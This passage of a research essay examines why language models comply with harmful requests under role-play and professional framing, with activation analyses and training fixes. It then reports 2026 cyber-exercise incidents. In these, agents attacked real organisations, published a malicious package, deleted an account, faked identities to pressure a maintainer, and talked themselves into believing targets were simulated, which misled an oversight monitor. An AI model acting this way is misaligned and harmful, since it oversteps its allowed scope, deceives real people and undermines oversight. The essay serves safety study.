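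The explanations can also be true together, so developers could not tell them apart by adding many stories to the refusal training. If the problem went away, the cause might have been thin coverage, but the same stories would also have taught the model that refusing matters more than playing the thief well, and that a procedure in a thief's speech works on real doors.

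## Why a model can recognise harm and still comply

Researchers have to change the story and keep everything else the same to find out why a model playing a thief explains what it would otherwise refuse to explain. They also have to examine the model's activations, because it could give the same harmful answer whether or not it recognised the harm. Several groups have now done one or both, and most of the work on activations uses fairly small open models, because outsiders can access their activations.

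### Four versions of each request

An obvious test is to compare a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a frame, meaning text that gives the model a role, a setting or instructions about how to answer. If the model refuses the plain request and answers the framed one, the frame made the difference, but its effect may not be specific to harmful requests. Role-play may make a model produce more text on any subject, and a longer prompt will change its activations whatever the extra words are.

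To rule this out, researchers write a harmless twin for each harmful request. The twin keeps the topic, grammar and kind of answer wanted, but drops the harmful aim. For example, the twin of a request for a way to open a neighbour's front door unnoticed might ask for a way to repair a neighbour's front door cheaply. Each request is given with and without the frame, so each pair produces four prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote such twins by hand for their study of role-play. The work is fiddly, and one of their twins still contained a harmful request while another was garbled, but leaving both out changed none of the results they rechecked by more than 0.81 percentage points.

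Refusal and *harmful compliance* (giving concrete help with the harmful aim) need separate scores, because a model can do neither if it rambles or discusses the subject safely. When Chowdhury and colleagues tested incomplete versions of their frames, two versions had almost the same refusal rate, 23.6% and 23.7%, but harmful compliance was 50.5% with one and 65.8% with the other. A reply can also open with an apology and then give the instructions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would count such a reply as a refusal, so they also had a second model judge whether each answer was safe.

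### How far framing moves refusal

In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) studied framing using a fairly mild harm, dishonest argument. Kanke prompted Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 to deflect from a claim by pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, attacking the speaker or changing the subject. The study used 80 claims, from "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup" to "The Earth is flat", and seven framings, and collected 23,990 answers.

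Averaged over models and prompts, refusal rates ranged from 19.3% to 30.3% depending on the claim. Changing the framing could make a much larger difference. GPT-5.5 refused 99.9% of requests that openly stated an intention to manipulate people, but none that presented the task as debate coaching. No model refused more than 0.6% of the coaching requests, whereas Claude refused 37.6% of plain requests and GPT-5.5 refused 32.8%. DeepSeek and Grok hardly refused anything in any framing.

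The coaching frame, which is educational rather than fictional, changed the answers as well as the refusals. Depending on the model, between 89.2% and 99.1% of the answers labelled the fallacy they contained. Teachers need labelled examples of bad arguments, so the models were probably right to give many of these answers, although a campaigner could still delete the label and use the argument.

Kanke concludes that models respond to the structure of a request rather than to its content. The evidence that structure matters is good, though each framing changed several things at once, including the model's role and the stated purpose. The evidence that content doesn't matter is weaker, because the claims differed in how true or controversial they were, but not much in how harmful it would be to deflect from them. A dishonest argument about football isn't obviously better or worse than one about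 the shape of the Earth, so a model that judged harm perfectly might also have refused to write either at similar rates.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rewrote 116 requests, keeping the misconduct the same, and gave both versions to eight models. The models refused 52% of the time when asked to carry out the misconduct, but the figure rose to 88% when the request became a question about whether it was acceptable. They still recognised at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, so a failure to recognise it cannot explain much of the difference. This is not very surprising, since a model can easily be helpful by telling someone that faking data is wrong, but disappoints them by declining to fake it. A model's judgement of an act is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help with it.

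### From the request to the start of the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for where inside a model role-play has its effect. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two standard collections of harmful requests, using four frames of their own. All four frames give the model a professional assignment instead of a part in a story, although at least one also uses the language of simulation. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of requests without a frame, depending on the model and the collection, and 0% to 10.4% with one, averaged over the four frames.

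A chat model reads the user's request, then a few formatting tokens that mark where its reply begins, and only then starts to write. The researchers recorded its activations at the request and at those formatting tokens. At each place they averaged the activations over the harmful requests, did the same for the harmless twins, and subtracted:

$$c = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

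This difference, the *harmful–benign contrast*, is a list of thousands of numbers that we can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. If the model processed the two kinds of request identically, the arrow would have zero length.

They calculated one contrast for the plain requests and another for the framed ones, and compared them with a projection score:

$$s = \frac{\langle c_{\text{framed}},\, c_{\text{plain}}\rangle}{\lVert c_{\text{plain}}\rVert^2}$$

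The top of the fraction is the inner product of the two contrasts, found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The bottom is the squared length of the plain contrast. A score of 1 means the framed contrast is as strong as the plain one along the plain one's direction, and a score of 0 means the framed contrast has no component along that direction.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each contrast has two numbers instead of thousands. At the request, the plain contrast is (10, 0) and the framed contrast is (9, 3). Their inner product is 90 and the squared length of the plain contrast is 100, so the score is 0.9. At the start of the answer, the plain contrast is again (10, 0) but the framed one is (3, 4), so the inner product is 30 and the score is 0.3. The framed contrast is half as long as the plain one and points in a different direction, and both changes lower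 the score.

Only a request that the model refuses when plain can lose its refusal, so the researchers set the others aside. They then separated the requests that the model stopped refusing inside the frame from those it went on refusing. Three models had some of each. Their scores, averaged over the frames and the last quarter of the layers, were as follows:

| Collection of requests | Effect of the frame | Score at the request | Score at the start of the answer |
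|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench | Refusal kept | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | Refusal lost | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench | Refusal kept | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The frames left most of the contrast intact at the request, whether or not the model went on to refuse. Much less of it remained at the start of the answer, and the least remained where the model had stopped refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues use *safety relay* for the proposed link that carries the distinction from the request to the decision, and *safety-relay attenuation* for its weakening. As in the invented example, the contrast both shrank and changed direction, but the shrinking more consistently distinguished cases where the model stopped refusing from those where it still refused.

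This pattern arises partly because a token's activations in these models depend only on the tokens before it, so any part of a frame that follows the request cannot affect the contrast at the request. The comparison was also flawed, because for three of the four models the plain prompts included a short standing instruction that the framed prompts lacked. However, Gemma, which had no such instruction in either case, showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11 on AdvBench when refusal was lost.

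The parts of a frame also interact. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each frame into a persona, a scenario and instructions about the answer, and tested every combination. In three of the models, the separate parts raised harmful compliance by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points, which add up to 21.6. All three together raised it by 66.3 points, from 13.9% to 80.2%. A developer who tested each part separately would badly underestimate their combined effect. The details of the interaction are less certain, because about 16% of the answers in the four-model version of this test were marked uncertain in grading, and in the worst case those answers could reverse the interaction's direction.

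These findings don't show whether the activations at the start of the answer cause the model to refuse or comply, so the researchers added the lost part of the contrast back while leaving the prompt unchanged. In the best settings, the models then refused every request that the frame had led them to answer. These settings were exploratory because the researchers chose and tested them on the same requests. The intervention also didn't work everywhere. In Qwen3-14B, it raised refusal by 99.2 points under one frame but by only 0.2 under another.

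In a more careful test on held-out requests, researchers reversed the average change that one part of the frame had produced in the model's activations at the start of its answer. Reversing the scenario's effect reduced harmful compliance in all four models when the frame had no persona. In Gemma, however, it raised refusal of harmful requests by 74.6 points and refusal of their harmless counterparts by 87.4. These activations influence whether a model refuses, but the edit seems to have made Gemma refuse almost everything instead of restoring its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

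### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Arditi and colleagues had studied the same region of the prompt two years earlier. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, and in each of 13 open chat models they found a single direction that refusal depended on. When they added this direction to the activations during harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

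The direction could represent either harm or refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model was about to answer a harmful one. At the last token before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would answer or refuse.

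This makes one of Chowdhury and colleagues' findings less surprising. For plain requests, the contrast at the start of the answer is between requests the model is about to refuse and twins it mostly answers. Inside a successful frame, the model answers both, so the contrast should shrink whatever the cause. The low score at the start of the answer therefore partly reflects the fact that the model isn't going to refuse. The high score at the request is more informative, because it is evidence against the idea that the frame hides the harm from the start.

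Zhao and colleagues also tried to show that the two signals have different functions. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" answers the question and isn't a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may indeed be shallow, and may bring out words that models have learned to use in refusals even when the model hasn't decided to decline.

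A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds are more like one another than like refusals of vague or impossible tasks. But all of them share a common core, which may be why one direction was enough for Arditi and colleagues.

A similar gap exists where no harm is involved. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) looked for an internal signal that a question has no answer and compared its direction with the one for safety refusals. The average cosine between them was 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. A model can apparently carry a signal that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. The gap between recognising a problem and declining therefore also occurs outside stories, though stories may widen it.

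Harmful and harmless requests produce different activations on average, but this doesn't show that the model knows a request is harmful. The difference could come from words such as "steal" or "unnoticed". Pairing each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a harmful aim has to be expressed in some words. Zhao and colleagues refer to the model's beliefs, but they define a belief as the cluster that a request's activations fall into.

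Testing such a signal on unfamiliar material is one way to check whether it reflects more than wording. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal and tried it on harmful requests that had got past refusal by persuasion. With the model Qwen2, it caught 75% of them, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. The 2025 study *False Sense of Security* reports much less encouraging results. Detectors trained on internal activations were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other kinds of data. The researchers conclude that the detectors had learned superficial patterns. Harmful requests clearly leave some trace inside the model, but that trace may not amount to understanding.

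### Training the two signals together

If a model registers harm without refusing, developers could try to train the link between the two directly. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) first compared three ways of getting past refusal and found that they affect the model's harm and refusal signals differently. Persona framing suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place before the answer. Persuasive rewording suppressed the harm signal instead, and hiding the request in another format suppressed both.

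Under persona framing and persuasive rewording, the signals for harm and for refusal were also both strong while the model was writing the first 32 tokens of the harmful answer. By then the model had already begun to comply, and it usually continued. The model has learned to continue text consistently, and refusals in its training data nearly always come at the beginning, so any resemblance to a person who realises halfway through a sentence that they shouldn't be saying it may be superficial.

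HARC trains the model to activate both signals whenever a request is harmful. For each harmful request, it adds this penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

The two *p*'s measure how closely the model's activations align with the harm and refusal directions, and *m* is the minimum that training aims for. For harmful requests, the penalty is zero if both reach *m*. For harmless requests, the penalty applies whenever either *p* is above zero. The same penalties apply to activations during the answer, so the model can still catch harm it missed in the request. Two further terms train it to write refusals to harmful requests and to stay close to its original behaviour on harmless ones.

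Chua and colleagues compared HARC with plain imitation of refusals, using the same training requests for both. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, across four kinds of attack together and for two of them separately. It also shows the share of harmless requests in a test called XSTest that the model wrongly refused.

| Model and training | All four attacks | Fictional scenarios | Disguised format | Wrongful refusals |
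|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 25.7% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

The results for fictional scenarios are very good, and wrongful refusals fell, although one might have expected them to rise. The term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour is probably part of the reason they fell. RepBend, another method in the same comparison, cut harmful answers from Qwen to 1.9% but made it refuse every harmless request in both tests of wrongful refusal.

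HARC did much less against disguised requests, which is expected because it strengthens a harm signal the model already has. Chua and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know how it works, and they found that someone who can retrain the model can undo it with a fairly small number of harmful examples. It is also unclear how HARC would affect the crime novelist. XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding requests are relevant to her, but a menacing speech by a thief may activate the harm signal much more strongly than a short question does. If so, coupling the signals could make the model refuse to write the speech, even though it teaches nobody anything about locks.

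### What the evidence says about the three explanations

Refusals might weaken because the model treats the harm as pretend, because it prioritises staying in character over refusing, or because its refusal training included too few stories. The first explanation is still possible even though the model continues to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because it could recognise a dangerous subject and still treat its own answer as harmless.

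Models that write out their reasoning before answering offer another kind of evidence. *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 80 personas, from moral paragons to villains, and adapted harmful tasks to suit each persona. When four models with visible reasoning played villains, their reasoning mentioned the risk in 54% to 93% of cases. It dismissed the consequences, for instance because this was only a story, in only 1% to 8%. In three of the four models, 90% to 94% of cases included a justification, such as a duty to stay faithful to the role. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, gave one in 17% of cases, but it often refused outright or failed to stay in character.

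This supports role fidelity over pretence as the explanation, and so does the effect of the personas. Without a persona, Qwen3-32b gave harmful answers to 58% of the tasks, compared with 86% as a villain and 16% as a paragon. Lu and colleagues had found a similar gap between a demon and an angel. The personas had different tasks, so Qin and colleagues swapped some between paragons and villains to try to account for this. A judge who saw only the model's written reasoning predicted, with 93.5% agreement, whether it would comply, so the reasoning was informative here even though it is an imperfect record of what produced an answer.

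Refusal nearly vanished under Chowdhury and colleagues' frames, which cast the model as a professional. Lu and colleagues found consultants and reviewers very close to the Assistant's own persona, so those frames may hardly move a model away from the Assistant. Role fidelity therefore can't simply mean playing a villain who lacks the Assistant's scruples. Perhaps a conscientious professional finishes the assignment, so that playing the role well and being helpful both lead the model to comply. Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the parts of Llama that respond to the scenario distinguish acting something out from analysing it, but the results also changed with the wording, so they could not tell.

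Thin training coverage explains disguised requests best, because the model shows little sign of recognising harm or refusing in those cases. In role-play the harm signal is mostly present, so the gap in training must lie between that signal and the refusal. HARC's results fit this. Chua and colleagues greatly improved results on fictional scenarios by strengthening that connection with a general collection of harmful requests, while plain imitation training on the same collection helped less. This suggests that a shortage of stories in the training data matters less than a weak link between recognising harm and refusing, though the shortage could be one reason the link is weak.

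Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably stop a model from complying. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-14B still complied harmfully with 91.1% of AdvBench requests inside Chowdhury and colleagues' frames. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models with poor safety scores whose refusal signal stays high while they reason, then drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better scores show little or no drop, so it isn't inherent to reasoning models.

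These explanations may apply differently to the strongest commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't measure. The pattern Chowdhury and colleagues found also holds for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, where harmful compliance rose from 2.5% to 34.2% under one frame, and for automatically generated frames on a small set of requests. But nearly all the internal evidence about role-play comes from English prompts, older open models and frames designed to succeed. We can learn little from it about agents, which may also recognise that an action is harmful and take it because they have been told that nothing around them is real.

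## Agents told that their surroundings are simulated

An agent may unlock a real building if an engineer types in the wrong address and tells it that the control system there is a replica. In 2026, several Claude models made similar mistakes in security tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had kept records of what the models did and wrote, so its researchers could replay parts of the tests with small changes and find out what would have stopped the models.

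### Four tests that reached the internet

The fullest account of these cases is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside firm. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is normal in tests of what a model can do.

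Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to hack a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and expected the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that check new packages. Mythos 5 then used one firm's login details to get into its live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target and came across a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked the company in four runs of the exercise, and in the worst run it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

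An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched elsewhere, broke into an unrelated company's systems, and stopped after recognising that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine.

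Anthropic's July report on the first three cases, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed them mainly to a mistaken belief. The models had been told that there was no internet, so they assumed that whatever they found was part of the exercise, and such exercises often contain realistic details. Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, a model's reliability in acting as its developers intend. It still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, and it was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

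In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. The July report had relied on the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic decided it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. If a false belief was the cause, better evidence should have changed the models' behaviour, which researchers could test.

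### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic's researchers mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning. To test what had caused a harmful action, they used *resampling*, which meant returning to a chosen point in a run, changing what the model had just seen, and letting it continue from there many times. When a continuation lasted several turns, another Claude model made up the results of the commands. The researchers also paused runs to ask the model what it thought it was doing.

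They first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed the result of each command from the original run, without any context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

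Some difference was to be expected, because the copies had not been told that they were in a simulation. A guest at a murder-mystery dinner is right to discount a convincing bloodstain, but should reconsider when an ambulance arrives. Mythos 5 instead tended to treat signs of reality as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. When security firms' scanners installed its package, it took the scanners for scripted actors.

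Mythos 5 also became more confident during the run that nothing was real. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. That figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250, out of nearly 1,900, and was close to zero when the package went out. The evidence can't explain this change, because by then the model had seen much more of the real internet.

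In the most direct test of the July explanation, the researchers added stronger signs of reality, such as genuine certificate details, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly the same as when the researchers added nothing or added signs of a simulation. Sometimes it noted that the registry looked real and wrote that it was proceeding anyway.

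A model that says a target may be real can still act on the chance that it isn't, so the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. It would avoid a target that was certainly real, but not one that was only probably real. This is dangerous in an agent because in ordinary work nobody is likely to tell it at the right moment that a target is real.

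### A reminder that wears off

The instructions in the original test had set no scope, so the researchers inserted a message shortly before a harmful action, telling Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems and accounts named in its task. Without this message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one more turn since, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three.

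Three turns are very few in a run of almost 1,900 actions, and the model could still read the message. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction it can still read. Chua and colleagues described something similar on a smaller scale, when models that had begun a harmful answer usually finished it despite strong harm and refusal signals. The other two incidents Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

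This is a problem for anyone who relies on a clear statement of the rules at the start. Salen and Zimmerman said that the magic circle needs constant maintenance, and people at a gaming table maintain it for one another all evening. An agent working alone for ten hours or more has only its own text to remind it of the rules, and in these runs most of that text was about how to reach the flag.

### Two models that responded differently

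The research model took the question of whether its surroundings were real more seriously than Mythos 5 did. After its target disappeared, it used roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. It found genuine security certificates, but also oddities such as replies that seemed to arrive too quickly, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real network, compared with 31% for the original. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

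The agent's decision to stop, which had seemed encouraging in July, may have been luck. The researchers replayed the run from the point where it recognised a real company, allowing up to ten further actions, and it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with an invented one. They also wrote the first words of its reasoning for it. It stopped every time when those words described the situation as real, 14% of the time when they were neutral, and never when they described the internet as simulated.

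The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model tends to continue consistently from what its reasoning has already stated. It does show that the research model would act on the right conclusion once it had one. Mythos 5 also gave up its route when a statement was unambiguous, so the two models are more alike than they appear from the numbers. The research model also kept looking for a way to finish. When shown only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it attacked none of the real targets but always began to search for others that might be simulated.

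Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When the researchers asked, it correctly identified the company as real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also described its access to the system as authorised. Its reasoning was that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers, since the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of replays, and still did so in about 67% when the researchers added evidence that the company was real, a registration record showing it was years old. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions involved reading without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission on its own in only 1.5% of replays, but when the researchers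 asked who had granted permission, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

The framing that led Opus 4.7 to do harm was "this is an exercise", not "this is a simulation". The early version of Opus 4.6 was similar. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Correcting only false claims about simulation would have left both models as dangerous as before.

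### The maintainer who was supposed to be invented

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed similar behaviour in July 2026. It had run one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise that targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

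In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

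Anthropic's tests had gone wrong partly because the models received false information about the internet. In the UK AISI test, the internet connection was intentional, and Mythos 5 invented much of the pretence itself by calling the people it targeted "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs affected real people or organisations. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

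UK AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on the same day in October. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Starting from the edited summary, they either let the model work for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

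With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. This shows that asking an agent whether an action is harmful is a poor way to predict whether it will take that action, as the tests of scientific misconduct also suggested. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. It might ignore a direct order from an operator less often, because a summary has less authority than an operator's instructions.

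The researchers also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave when it said that the maintainer was simulated. Across the tested models, they identified 15 kinds of reasoning that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly use such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a fake clock, although Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026.

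In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 reasoned that no responsible organiser would let players attack an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. A player in an ordinary game might reason the same way and would usually be right, because organisers do take care to keep outsiders safe. But a rule against attacking outsiders protects them only if players check for them, and Mythos 5 used the rule as evidence that there was nobody to protect.

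All of these invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were random, some would have suggested that the maintainer was real. Lack of ability can't explain them either, since Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 used a form of *motivated reasoning*, in which the conclusion depends partly on what would let the model finish its task. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*.

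### Models from other developers

In the main version of the experiment, six of the seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The six included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Claude models. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

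These runs all began in the middle of an attack that Mythos 5 had started, which may have made the other models more likely to continue it. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also used 100 new simulated exercises, each with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they read its reasoning to find out why.

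| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
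| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone further. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later models attacked more often, based on tests run before GPT-6 Astra's public release. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs.

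GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. It may have behaved as it would on the real internet, or it may have treated the exercise as fiction. Its attacks still broke the stated scope. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had said so while targeting real people. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also reported incidents in which their models attacked real outside systems, so the problem isn't specific to one developer's training.

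### Why newer Claude models attacked less

Anthropic also built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are much higher than those UK AISI found, probably in part because Anthropic counted faking an identity as severe and used an auditor model that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 had a far higher rate than its successors in both sets of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why.

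Anthropic favours training as the explanation. It had developed exercises in which a task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises of this kind and another without them. Training for the second version also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake.

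Its best evidence comes from a later experiment that started from a half-trained copy of Mythos 5. The copy's reasoning averaged about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. Further training with a wider range of these exercises lowered the average to about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5, trained from the same starting point, scored about 4.1.

Järviniemi and colleagues are less sure that alignment has improved, because the newer Claude models were much more likely to recognise the exercises as alignment tests and may have behaved well for that reason. In Anthropic's experiment, both versions started from the same point, so training clearly changed something. But the scores also came from simulated tests, and a model might score better because it had become better at spotting them. Better alignment and better test recognition could both have contributed, and measuring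 how much each did would require tests that the newer models can't tell from ordinary work.

The origin of Mythos 5's habit is also uncertain, and Anthropic found no single root cause. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that a website or application was simulated. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was in a sandbox, so the excuse was true in training and became false only when the model behaved the same way on the real internet. The behaviour became less common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't consistently rewarding it.

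### How talk of simulation misled a monitor

A model's explanations also affect the safeguards that read them. Anthropic's offline monitoring uses another Claude model to check records of an agent's work for sabotage or extreme recklessness. When researchers ran part of this system on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted and harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

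Hiding the reasoning from monitors altogether would make some harm harder to detect. The same monitor caught the research model's incident mainly because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. The commands and results alone did not make it clear that anyone had been harmed. Monitors therefore need to see the reasoning in case it contains such admissions, but they can't rely on any excuses it gives. Comparing a monitor's verdicts with and without the reasoning might be one way to use the admissions without being misled by the excuses.

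Other safeguards did better, though not uniformly. Anthropic found that newly built monitors, which block an agent mid-task, reliably caught these behaviours. A classifier that approves or denies each action in its coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The classifier's instructions allow ordinary capture-the-flag activity, which the research model's attack resembled unusually closely. The exercise framing therefore weakened a safeguard outside the model as well as the model's own judgement.

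Models sometimes claim to be in a simulation during ordinary work too. OpenAI detected such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. People can also supply the false frame deliberately, and real attackers have told models that their break-ins were authorised security tests. A monitor that accepts such a claim without outside evidence has the same weakness as the agent it watches.

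### False belief, biased reasoning or indifference

These incidents have at least three possible explanations. The agents may have been sincerely mistaken about their situation. They may have biased their reasoning towards whatever conclusion let them continue. Or they may not have cared much whether the target was real, in which case the talk of simulation had little to do with what they did.

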